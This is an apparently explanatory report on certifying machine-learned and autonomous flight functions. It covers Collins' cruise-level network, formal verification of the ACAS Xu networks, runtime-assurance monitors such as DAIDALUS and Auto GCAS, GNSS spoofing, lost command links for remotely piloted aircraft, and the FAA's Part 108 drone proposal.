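The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before delivery and then stay fixed, up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. NASA (2024) chose a similar focus when it catalogued the evidence an approval might need. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B. Reinforcement learning will not be covered until a second issue, and the committee's study of what that would require is due in June 2027. A manufacturer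 could therefore use the first issue for the climb predictor in an advisory system, but not for a learned planner with authority to climb by itself and no independent monitor.

EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the product.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function

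Collins Aerospace has taken a learned function partway through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network instead of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. On the example flight, it might suggest flight level 370 because the aircraft would burn less fuel there. The pilot would still decide whether to request that level, and the controller would decide whether to allow it.

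Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. Ford told the panel that the capability wasn't new and the aim was to test the route to certification. The company began with a paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. After more than a year of work, the FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

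The issue paper settles what evidence Collins has to provide. It does not approve a finished product, and neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues mention an aircraft flying with the function. Cofer, one of Bezzecchi's co-authors, also works for Collins, so both published accounts come at least partly from the applicant.

The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage and no trace from code to low-level requirements. The agreement therefore avoided the two objectives least suited to a neural network. Level D was a sensible place to start, and the FAA held the network to the normal standard for that level, but the case is a weak precedent for more critical functions. If the rerouting system flew to flight level 370 without pilot approval, a wrong climb could be catastrophic, and the same kind of recommendation would need level A evidence somewhere in the design.

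### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

The best-studied learned function in aviation is a research version of ACAS Xu, the drone member of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. In an early version of ACAS Xu, the horizontal part of the table used to score advisories took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer, so researchers at Stanford University trained neural networks to give nearly the same scores.

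Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are the costs of advising "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so the whole set has about 600,000 and fits in 2.4 megabytes.

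#### Proving something about every input

Testing can sample the inputs to these networks but can't cover them all. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that can prove a statement about every input in a given range.

It works because the networks use a very simple function between layers, which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A toy network shows the idea. Suppose it has one input *x*, between 0 and 5, and calculates how much more "clear of conflict" costs than a turn:

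*d* = 2 − max(0, *x* − 4)

If *x* is 4 or less, *d* is 2. If *x* is between 4 and 5, *d* is 6 − *x*, which is at least 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible values of *x*, so *d* is always positive and the network never selects "clear of conflict".

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU functions, which could in principle give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property being checked and rules out most combinations without examining them one by one. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds.

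One property required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead of the drone and flying towards it. The researchers defined this as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3 degrees of the nose, an almost exactly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet a second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft. Reluplex proved the property for 42 of the 45 networks in about eight hours of computing. The researchers left out the other three, which apply when no advisory is active and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least a minute.

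#### What the proof leaves out

At those speeds, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they are less than one second apart. The proof rules out an absurd answer at the last moment, but it doesn't show that the network would have ordered a turn early enough to prevent the collision.

It also covers only a single decision, while an encounter involves a sequence of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters under generous assumptions (perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew straight) and still found cases in which the networks led to a collision. A network can therefore satisfy properties like this one and still fail to prevent a collision.

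The proof assumes that the inputs are correct, so it would not apply if a faulty sensor gave a wrong position. Someone also has to choose the properties to check. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. This can mean that the network is wrong or that the property was badly chosen, and an engineer has to find out which. Collins Aerospace reports that Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, also found unintended behaviour in a Boeing collision avoidance network.

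#### Progress by 2025 and 2026

Verification has become much faster. The tools' developers hold an annual competition that still includes the ACAS Xu networks, and by 2025 the best tools could settle nearly all of the ACAS Xu problems within the roughly two minutes allowed for each. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a project on approving machine learning, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and camera-based maintenance inspection.

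*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification is impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons because the problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases can take exponentially longer as the network grows. That seems too pessimistic for narrow questions, because tools in the competition have proved properties of much larger image networks, such as that a tiny change in brightness won't alter the answer. For a camera that has to detect aircraft, the bigger obstacle is that nobody can express "every image that contains an aircraft" as a range of pixel values, and faster tools won't help until somebody can state the property.

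Another option is to use the network only where it agrees with the original table, and keep the parts of the table that cover the remaining cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) belongs to this line of work. This approach saves less memory than replacing the whole table, but the evidence rests on a comparison with a table that engineers have already checked.

### Keep learning out, or certify it by behaviour?

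Ford argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however it is implemented. AIA, the US aerospace manufacturers' association, agrees. It wants regulators to hold AI to the same safety requirements as a conventional system with the same risk, and to leave to others matters such as bias, which EASA's ethics assessment covers.

Traceability shows that the code matches the requirements, not that the requirements are right. The filter on the Qantas A330 and the software in MCAS were conventional, and people could read every line. A ban on all software that learns would also exclude camera systems that might detect an aircraft with no transponder, which a conventional system could miss.

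However, behaviour is hard to establish at the highest levels, because no manufacturer can test for billions of hours. Conventional software has the same problem, and DO-178C deals with it by adding evidence from inside the program. A neural network offers much less of that evidence. Airbus could fix the A330's software by finding and rewriting the rule that let false readings through, but engineers who retrain a network to remove one mistake may change all its parameters and then have to recheck the cases that used to work. Durand hopes regulators and industry can agree on a way to update trained models without full recertification, but no such method exists yet.

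The choice should depend on whether engineers can state the required behaviour and check it over the whole range of inputs. They can do both for the climb predictor. They could use a verification tool to try to prove that the network never predicts a climb rate more than 100 feet a minute above the one in the performance tables, and never predicts a faster climb for a heavier aircraft. With four or five inputs and a small network, a tool should be able to determine whether both properties hold. Proof of both would be much stronger evidence than the 1.7% bound, provided the tables are right.

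The storm forecast is harder, because no table contains the correct answer. A forecast network could still be useful if conventional code let it widen the 20-mile margin but never reduce it. The worst error would then usually be an unnecessary detour, although the extra turn could bring the aircraft closer to other traffic. The separation and terrain checks have exact conventional solutions, so using a network for them would add a certification problem without any benefit.

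## Checking and limiting the system's decisions in flight

Ground tests will miss some mistakes, so designers can also have the aircraft check the rerouting system's decisions during flight. In runtime assurance, a complex planner proposes a manoeuvre and a simpler function, the runtime monitor, checks it. If the check fails, a fallback takes over. The planner can contain a neural network or other software that is hard to certify, as long as engineers have verified the monitor and the fallback.

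The idea predates the current interest in machine learning. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper on control systems and a 2001 paper that described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

### The parts and what developers must show

The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), which engineers call F3269. ASTM, a US standards body, wrote it for drones but expects that it may also suit some aspects of aircraft with pilots. Its architecture has five parts:

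| Part | Job | In the example climb |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on what the other parts can trust | Rejects old traffic reports |
| Complex function | Does the task without full assurance | Plans the climb |
| Safety monitor | Looks for unsafe behaviour and selects the planner or the fallback | Checks the climb for conflicts |
| Switch | Sends only the selected command to the aircraft | Passes the climb to the autopilot or blocks it |
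| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the aircraft safe | Holds flight level 350 and alerts the crew |

Every part except the planner needs the assurance level that the planner's task would normally require. If a wrong climb could be catastrophic, that is level A. Nagarajan and colleagues also require that, wherever the planner operates, a monitor can detect its mistakes and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must supply it or stop the planner from operating there.

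Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to establish what developers have to show. The aircraft must start in a safe state and stay safe between checks while the planner is in control. The monitor must hand over while the fallback can still work, and the fallback must keep the aircraft safe from any state in which that handover can happen. The proof assumes almost nothing about how the planner works beyond limits such as its maximum speed.

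The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit it protects. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, a drone moves aside for an oncoming vehicle, and the distance at which it must react has this form:

trigger distance = minimum distance + closing speed × (delay + time to get clear)

The example aircraft needs 2 minutes to climb from flight level 350 to 370, and it closes at 15 miles a minute on oncoming traffic at level 360. If the monitor's checks and the switch together take up to 8 seconds, the trigger distance rises from 35 miles to about 37 (5 + 15 × (0.13 + 2)). If the fallback is a pilot who needs 20 seconds to react, as the pilot over Austin did, the trigger distance rises by another 5 miles.

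The fallback must also change as the climb proceeds. One minute in, the aircraft is at level 360, and an oncoming aircraft that was 35 miles away is now 20 miles ahead at the same height. Levelling off there would be the worst response. Continuing to 370 takes another minute and barely preserves the 5 miles of separation, while returning to 350 takes slightly longer and needs a new clearance. If the oncoming aircraft turns out to be only 15 miles away instead of 20, neither option works, and the crew has to rely on TCAS. Blocking a bad climb before it starts is therefore much better.

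A planner that the monitor has blocked may try again a second later. To stop control from switching rapidly back and forth, the designers could block a climb when traffic is within 37 miles and allow it again only when the traffic is more than 40 miles away.

ASTM also wants manufacturers to be able to upgrade the planner after certification with little new approval work. This would partly solve the problem of retraining a neural network, but the manufacturer still has to measure how often each new version goes wrong. If the monitor misses one bad climb in 1,000 and a new planner proposes bad climbs ten times as often, ten times as many get through.

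### How DAIDALUS finds a clear heading or altitude

NASA has already written software that could do the monitor's traffic check. *DAIDALUS*, by Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, describes a program that helps remote pilots keep drones "well clear" of other aircraft. The program is now the reference version in the US standard for such systems, and the US Navy's Guardian system uses it, according to Dutle's *Formal Methods in the Field Air* (2024).

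DAIDALUS defines "well clear" with distances and times. By default, two aircraft are too close if they are within 450 feet vertically and either are within 4,000 feet horizontally or are on course to pass within that distance with 35 seconds or less to go, by a measure similar to the one in TCAS. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 450 knots each reach the 35-second limit when they are about 8.8 nautical miles apart.

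To find safe headings, the program:

1. projects each nearby aircraft straight ahead at its present speed;
2. simulates its own aircraft turning, one degree at a time, and then flying straight;
3. marks a heading as a conflict if it would bring the aircraft too close to any other within a set lookahead time;
4. marks all the headings beyond that point too, if the turn itself would bring the aircraft too close.

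The unmarked headings are free of conflict. The program treats speeds and climb rates similarly, and version 2 also covers target altitudes. If every option leads to a conflict, the program looks for the manoeuvres that restore a safe distance soonest while keeping a smaller minimum distance until then.

The rerouting monitor would need different settings, because controllers keep airliners 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart. DAIDALUS treats a gap exactly equal to the limit as too small, so the vertical setting must be slightly under 1,000 feet, or the program would flag correctly separated traffic. The lookahead must also cover the whole manoeuvre. The climb takes 4 minutes at 500 feet a minute, so a 3-minute lookahead would miss a conflict in the last minute.

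#### What NASA has proved

NASA used a theorem prover to prove properties of the program's mathematical model, and Dutle lists three main results. The model predicts a loss of safe distance at a given time if and only if the projected paths produce one. A manoeuvre the model marks as clear has no conflict within the lookahead time. The model issues an alert exactly when its guidance marks the current path as a conflict.

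The team also proved that, under its definition of "well clear", both aircraft in an encounter always agree on whether they are well clear, and a conflict can't disappear and then return if neither manoeuvres. This work helped rule out two of three proposed definitions, according to NASA slides.

These results apply to the model, which uses exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. To check the actual code, Muñoz and colleagues ran it and the model through 95 difficult encounters, and their outputs differed at fewer than 0.1% of the time steps. For one module, Bernardes Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues, in *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, generated code that warns whenever rounding might change the answer, and proved that it catches every such case. This proof is stronger evidence than testing, but it doesn't cover the whole program.

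DAIDALUS's assumption that other aircraft will fly straight matters more in practice, because near a storm they may well turn. It recalculates when new data arrive, but it can't predict those turns. It also doesn't filter bad data, which is the surrounding system's job according to NASA's documentation.

### Running the climb through the monitor

Suppose the planner proposes the climb to flight level 370 when an oncoming aircraft is 40 miles away at flight level 360. As in the earlier example of a badly trained network, the planner predicts a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute when its own aircraft can manage only 500.

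| Check | Requirement | This proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, at the planner's climb rate | At least 37 miles away | 40 miles | Pass |
| Terrain | At least 2,000 feet below | More than 20,000 feet below | Pass |
| Aircraft performance | Climb rate no higher than in the performance tables | 1,000 feet a minute; tables give 500 | Fail |
| Age of traffic data | Under 10 seconds | 3 seconds | Pass |
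| Clearance | Same route and level as the controller approved | Cleared to 370 | Pass |

A climb at 500 feet a minute would require the oncoming aircraft to be at least 67 miles away, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor catches the mistake because it takes the climb rate from the tables rather than the network. If it had used the planner's prediction, it would have allowed the climb.

The monitor is much less useful against errors in prediction. Suppose a second storm lies south of the first, leaving a gap 44 miles wide, and the planner routes the aircraft through the middle. The route is more than 20 miles from both storms, so it passes every check. But each storm is spreading into the gap at 30 knots. When the aircraft gets there about 11 minutes later, the gap has narrowed to about 33 miles, and the aircraft passes about 16.5 miles from each storm.

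A monitor that repeats the check will detect the shrinking margin soon after the turn, but there is no simple fallback. An airliner at this speed needs about 13 miles of sideways room to turn back, even with 25 degrees of bank. Turning back in the gap would bring it within about 4 miles of one storm.

Giving the monitor its own storm forecast would make the monitor more complicated, and that forecast could be wrong in the same way as the planner's. A simpler rule is for the monitor to approve the route only up to the last point from which the aircraft could still turn back or climb with its full margin, then check again before the aircraft goes farther. This fits the coverage test, which allows the planner to operate only where a fallback exists. The rule will sometimes reject a gap between storms that would have stayed open.

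### A hundred false interventions for each correct one

Suppose the planner produces a bad plan once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and the monitor wrongly rejects a good one once in 1,000 hours (10⁻³). Even if the monitor catches nearly every bad plan, the ratio is

10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 100 false interventions for each correct one

A thousand aircraft each flying ten hours a day would have ten false interventions a day and a correct one every ten days. Most pilots would see only false interventions and might reasonably start to dismiss them all. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard warned that false triggers undermine users' confidence.

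A better planner would increase the ratio of good plans rejected to bad plans caught, because there would be fewer bad plans to catch. Wider margins would also increase it, because the monitor would reject more good plans. Waiting for three bad readings a second apart can help, but it adds a 2-second delay, during which oncoming traffic gets half a mile closer. The wait filters out a single noisy position report, but not an error that persists, such as a wrong aircraft weight.

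False interventions can also be dangerous. If they occurred at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour and one in a million put the aircraft on a collision course, the risk would be 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the entire limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Interrupting a good climb at flight level 360 is riskier than rejecting a good proposal before the aircraft acts on it, which is fairly safe because the crew can review the proposal and make their own plan.

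### Auto GCAS

The best field evidence for this approach comes from fighters. Auto GCAS (the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to that kind of crash. ASTM F3269 includes a ground collision avoidance system as a worked example, in which the pilot's flying takes the place of the planner.

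The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was designed to follow three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them, losing its protection. Air Combat Command describes the second rule as activating only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

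According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and waits until the last instant to intervene. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. Waiting reduces false interventions because a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so by then.

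The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014, and it had saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots died in collisions with the ground late that year, when the programme had only just begun. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a pilot saved by the system, a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces and could not have responded to a warning.

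Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, probably because the counts date from different times. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Some of these pilots might have recovered without it, though the unconscious trainee is a very strong case in its favour. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into the ground. Neither count includes unwanted activations, so the ratio of false to correct interventions cannot be calculated from them.

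Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because it needs only a few seconds to pull up. The monitor on the example flight must reject the climb while the other aircraft is 37 miles away, when nobody can be sure that a collision would follow. The monitor can still follow the same order of priorities by blocking doubtful climbs before they start and leaving last-moment action to TCAS.

The Air Force has also developed a version for collisions between aircraft and combined the two. When there are several monitors, they can call for conflicting manoeuvres. For example, turning away from a storm might mean turning towards traffic. F3269 requires the monitor to resolve this and send the switch one clear choice, but leaves the order of priority to the designer. For an airliner, terrain and traffic should come before weather.

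### Satellite navigation jamming and spoofing

A good monitor still fails if it uses the same wrong position as the planner. In the safety assessment, this shared error made the risk of a collision course 100 times as high. Hostile interference with satellite navigation is now a common cause of such errors. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the receiver usually reports that it has no position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver can report a wrong position as valid.

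OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported that losses of satellite signal rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. Most of this interference was near conflict zones, so a flight across the United States is much less exposed than one over the Black Sea or the eastern Mediterranean. In September 2023, a business jet receiving spoofed signals nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

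Spoofing has also set off false "pull up" warnings in airliners at cruising height, because their terrain warning systems looked up the wrong place on the map. Crews who hear such warnings repeatedly may start to distrust real ones. Auto GCAS also relies on satellite navigation and a terrain map, so it could have a similar weakness if nothing else on board contradicted the false position.

Traffic data has the same problem, because aircraft normally broadcast positions that they get from satellites. These positions can also be wrong without any interference. Each broadcast has only 35 bits for a position, so it fits about 1,800 places on Earth, and the receiver has to work out which one is right. Dutle reports that NASA found mistakes in the official decoding requirements that could put an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position. Until NASA corrected them, DAIDALUS could have given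 the wrong advice even if its own software had been proved correct.

Several sources can expose a false position:

- Inertial sensors measure the aircraft's own movement and need no outside signal. They can drift by about 2 miles an hour. A spoofed position that slid by a tenth of a mile a minute would differ from the inertial position by at least 4 miles after an hour. On many aircraft, satellite positions continually correct the inertial ones, so the monitor needs an uncorrected version.
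- Ground radio beacons give the aircraft's distance from known points and don't drift, but there are none in mid-ocean.
- TCAS measures the distance to other aircraft by timing their transponders' replies. It can contradict a false traffic position, though its range may fall short of the 37 miles needed here.
- A controller's radar can show both aircraft, which is another reason to keep the controller's approval.

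If these sources disagree by more than the 2-mile allowance in the trigger distance, the monitor should block the climb and give the crew the reason. With the controller's approval, the crew could still fly a heading around the storm without satellite navigation, because the aircraft's own weather radar shows where the storm is relative to the nose.

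## Approving operations with no pilot on board

When the monitor on the example flight blocks a climb, two pilots handle the problem. With no pilot on board, the alert has to reach someone on the ground, and that person's answer has to get back to the aircraft. A regulator approving such a flight therefore has to assess the radio link, the control room and its staff as well as the aircraft.

### Delay and loss on the command link

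A remote pilot controls the aircraft over a command link, which can run through ground radio stations or satellites. *Reliable Robotics Pursues FAA Certification for Network-Agnostic UAS Datalink System* (Oxford, 2026) describes the link that a Californian company is developing for an automated Cessna Caravan. The link uses Iridium's satellites in low orbit, Viasat's in geostationary orbit, and ground radio in busy areas such as airports.

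A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometres up, so a command takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft, and the confirmation takes as long to return. The example aircraft flies about 360 feet in that half-second. The delay hardly matters for a turn due in three minutes, but it would make hand-flying a landing difficult, so the onboard autopilot has to steer. The aircraft should also respond to resolution advisories by itself, because a 10-second interruption to the link would last twice the reaction time TCAS allows.

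Two satellite networks protect the flight from the failure of either one, but not from a fault they share. If each were down 1% of the time, independently of the other, both would be down 0.01% of the time. If both connect to a control room whose network is down 0.1% of the time, the remote pilot would be cut off about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often.

Losing the link may also cut the ground pilot off from the controller. In 2026 Joby Aviation flew an autonomous Caravan across the United States in stages, with a safety pilot in the cockpit. According to Case, in *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight*, a pilot on the ground was in charge and spoke to controllers over the aircraft's radios, at times from more than 3,700 kilometres away. If that pilot lost the link, they would lose the radio too and need a telephone line to the control centre. The Caravan diverted around severe weather,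 much as the example flight has to, but Case doesn't specify whether the software or the ground pilot chose the diversions.

Some aircraft would rely on the command link to reach rerouting software in a data centre or to receive storm images. If the link failed, they would lose the software or the images at the same moment as contact with their remote pilot. An aircraft with nobody on board should therefore carry rerouting software and a weather radar that work without the link.

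### A lost link 69 miles from the storm

Suppose the example flight is now a freighter with a remote pilot and nobody on board. The system finds the detour when the storm is 80 miles ahead. A minute later the link fails, before the pilot has asked for the turn. The system waits 30 seconds in case the link comes back, then treats it as lost. The storm is now 69 miles away, and the aircraft has just under two minutes left to start the turn, or four and a half to start the climb.

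In the United States, an aircraft in this position sets its transponder to 7400, the code for a lost link. The controller then knows what has failed, but also needs to know where the aircraft will go. The designers could have chosen any of these rules:

| Rule | What the aircraft does | Distance from the storm | What the controller can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly the cleared route | Continues at flight level 350 | 3,000 feet above the tops, if they stop growing | The whole path |
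| Preset contingency | Holds its course for 60 seconds, then turns 27 degrees right towards an agreed point | Just over 20 miles to the side | The whole path, if the controller has the plan |
| Free replanning | Turns at once onto the best route it can find, and may change it later | At least 20 miles, if its data are right | Very little until it turns |

The cleared route is the easiest for the controller but may be the worst for the aircraft. The aircraft will reach the storm in a little over nine minutes. If the storm's tops rise by 500 feet a minute, they will be about 1,600 feet above the aircraft by then. A crew would see the storm growing and turn, or declare an emergency, but a freighter following this rule would fly into it.

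Free replanning deals best with the storm, but suppose another aircraft is 15 miles to the south, flying east at the same speed and level. If the freighter turns 23 degrees right without warning, the two will be 5 miles apart in about three and a half minutes. The controller has to notice the turn, guess where it will end and move the other aircraft, and the freighter may change course again when it receives the next radar image.

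A preset contingency avoids both problems if someone has chosen it with this storm in mind. Operators normally set lost-link routes before departure, when nobody knows exactly where the storms will be, so the route might run straight through the storm. The remote pilot should therefore update it during the flight. In this case, the pilot and the controller could have agreed on the turn ten minutes earlier, when the storm first threatened the route.

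The best default is for the aircraft to follow its preset contingency plan, with limited authority to replan. It could leave the agreed route if a storm spread across it, but only after announcing the new track by radio and giving the controller time to move other traffic. Collision avoidance would still take priority. The remote pilot could meanwhile telephone the control centre to confirm the plan, but this helps only if the aircraft will reliably follow it.

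### One supervisor, three aircraft

Remote operation saves little on staffing if every aircraft still needs its own pilot, so developers want one person to supervise several. Suppose a remote pilot has three aircraft like the example flight, and each detour again takes 90 seconds to check and agree with the controller. If all three aircraft meet the storm line at once, the first can turn after 90 seconds, the second after 180 and the third after 270, which is 62 seconds past its 208-second limit.

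One remote pilot could reroute three aircraft in time if they arrived two minutes apart. A safe limit on the number of aircraft per pilot therefore depends on how often problems coincide, which average workload doesn't show well. A storm can leave several aircraft needing help at once, and a power cut in the control room would disconnect all three. The operator should base the limit on bad weather and have a second qualified person ready to take over some of the aircraft.

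### Reliable Robotics, Wisk and Merlin

Three companies are developing systems that differ in how much of the decision they leave to people:

| Programme | Who decides a route change | Latest reported status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | The remote pilot, with the controller's clearance; the aircraft resolves traffic conflicts | Test flights; not yet certified |
| Wisk's Generation 6 air taxi | The aircraft, supervised from the ground; the exact division is unsettled | Early test flights; type certificate applied for |
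| Merlin Pilot | The pilots on board | Third of four software reviews passed in New Zealand; not yet certified |

The FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program lets companies work with states and cities to fly real missions before their aircraft have a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. The programme includes eVTOLs, which are electric aircraft that take off vertically, and other types of aircraft. A cargo aircraft from Elroy Air made the programme's first flights with nobody on board in Louisiana in late August 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

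At Reliable Robotics, the remote pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and responds to controllers' instructions. The company says that its radar and a version of ACAS X handle traffic conflicts autonomously, and that the FAA has accepted its certification plans. These plans describe how the company will show that the system meets the rules, so the FAA's acceptance does not mean it has found the system compliant.

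AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* reports the FAA's announcement of an October demonstration. In it, the agency's head described test flights as a source of data. The announcement did not specify whether anyone was on board, but AIN reports that there was a safety pilot, while the remote pilot sat in Mountain View, California. The company flew a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, but the Albuquerque flight tested remote control with a human backup.

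Wisk's Generation 6 air taxi would carry passengers without a pilot on board from the start. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) identifies it as the model in Wisk's application for a type certificate. It first flew in December 2025. A second aircraft has since begun hover and low-speed tests, and Military Aerospace's *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft* lists the change from vertical to wing-borne flight among the tests still to come.

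The aircraft is meant to fly itself under the supervision of a person on the ground. A 2022 concept by Boeing and Wisk assigned one supervisor to up to three aircraft. Nobody has yet settled which decisions the supervisor must make. Wisk expects its flights in Texas to help define the role and to inform FAA rules on airworthiness, risk to people on the ground and pilot certification. When Wisk announced its selection for the federal programme, it described this as a way to "begin operations". But AIN counts only three manufacturers testing autonomous flight in the programme, evidently Elroy, Joby and Reliable, so Wisk had probably not started by the end of November.

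Merlin (2026) describes a system for large cargo aircraft that would keep the pilots but manage equipment and communications for them, so that they can concentrate on decisions that require judgement. Merlin's longer-term goal is full autonomy from take-off to touchdown.

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority leads Merlin's certification, in coordination with the FAA. In early August, Merlin (2026) announced that its flight control computer and automated communication system had passed the third of the four usual software reviews, which checks that developers have tested the software against its requirements. The company and the authority have also agreed on what evidence the language-processing software needs. CAPA's *Merlin announces USD80m PIPE investment* reports that Merlin has an experimental airworthiness certificate, which allows test flights towards approval.

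Later in August the authority certified Merlin as a design organisation. Merlin (2026) fairly presents this as evidence of the quality of its engineering, since the authority had to examine the company's staff, procedures and record-keeping. The certificate lets Merlin's engineers approve some design changes themselves, as Ryan (2026) also reports, but it is not an approval of the autonomy system.

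### The FAA's Part 108 proposal for drones

General rules may come sooner for drones that fly low. US operators now need case-by-case permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would make such flights routine. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet.

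#### Who is responsible, and for what

Under the proposal, these flights would have no pilot in command. The operator, usually a company, would be responsible for them. It would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee the safety of the whole operation, and flight coordinators to watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's licence. The FAA would issue permits for smaller or lower-risk operations, and certificates for larger ones, which it would oversee more closely.

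The proposal would also replace the usual certification of each design. A manufacturer would test its drone against industry standards that the FAA had accepted, then submit a declaration of compliance. If the FAA accepted the declaration, the drone would need neither a type certificate nor an airworthiness certificate. This process would be much quicker, but the FAA would examine less of the design. That trade-off is easier to defend for a delivery drone flying at 300 feet than for a freighter at 35,000 feet.

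#### Automated traffic services

Operators would rely largely on software to keep the drones apart. The companies providing this service, called automated data service providers, would need their own FAA certificates under a new Part 146 (unrelated to New Zealand's Part 146). An operator would send the service the blocks of airspace it planned to use and the times. The service would compare them with other operators' plans and report any overlap.

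If one operator has reserved a block of airspace for a drone from 12:00 to 12:04 and a second operator wants it at 12:02, the second could wait two minutes or choose another route. During the flight, a service would check that each drone stayed inside its blocks and warn the operators if one left. Drones could therefore change route many times a day without a controller or pilot considering any of the changes. The operator would still be responsible for the flight and the provider for the quality of its service, but they could dispute who was responsible if the service wrongly reported that a block was free.

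These services would not detect a light aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. The proposal would generally require such an aircraft to give way to drones, except near take-off or landing, in the busiest controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. More than half the comments on the proposal addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Pilots have good reason to object, because they can't give way to a drone they haven't seen, and small drones are hard to see from a moving cockpit.

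#### Status in December 2026

The FAA had not published the final Part 108 rule at the start of December 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, and the White House office that reviews regulations had held the text since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. In July, a senior transport official said the final version would be very close to the public one, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Details could still change, especially on right of way.

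### Operational control when nobody makes each decision

For larger aircraft, US rules still assume that a person makes the important decisions in flight. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for ASTM's committee on autonomy, examines what happens when software makes them instead. Operational control is the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. Airline managers exercise it by approving procedures, and dispatchers and pilots by applying those procedures to each flight. If software decides to fly around a storm, the manufacturer is partly making a decision that used to belong to the airline's staff.

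Blanks and colleagues argue that only people and organisations can be accountable, and that accountability should normally stay with the operator. They compare automation to outsourced maintenance. An airline can pay another company to overhaul an engine, but it still has to make sure the company did the work properly.

The comparison is only partly helpful, because an airline can audit a repair shop against written instructions but may have no way to tell why a planner chose one gap between storms over another. The paper acknowledges this and calls for manufacturers to make the automation transparent and adjustable. On the example flight, the airline should be able to set a 30-mile storm margin if it wants one, and the manufacturer should explain the consequences, such as more detours and more days when no route meets the margin.

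The paper also separates control from command. Control means flying the aircraft, which automation can largely do. Command includes the pilot in command's power to break a rule in an emergency, which even the airline itself doesn't have. A remote pilot who has lost the link still has that legal power but can't use it to direct the aircraft.

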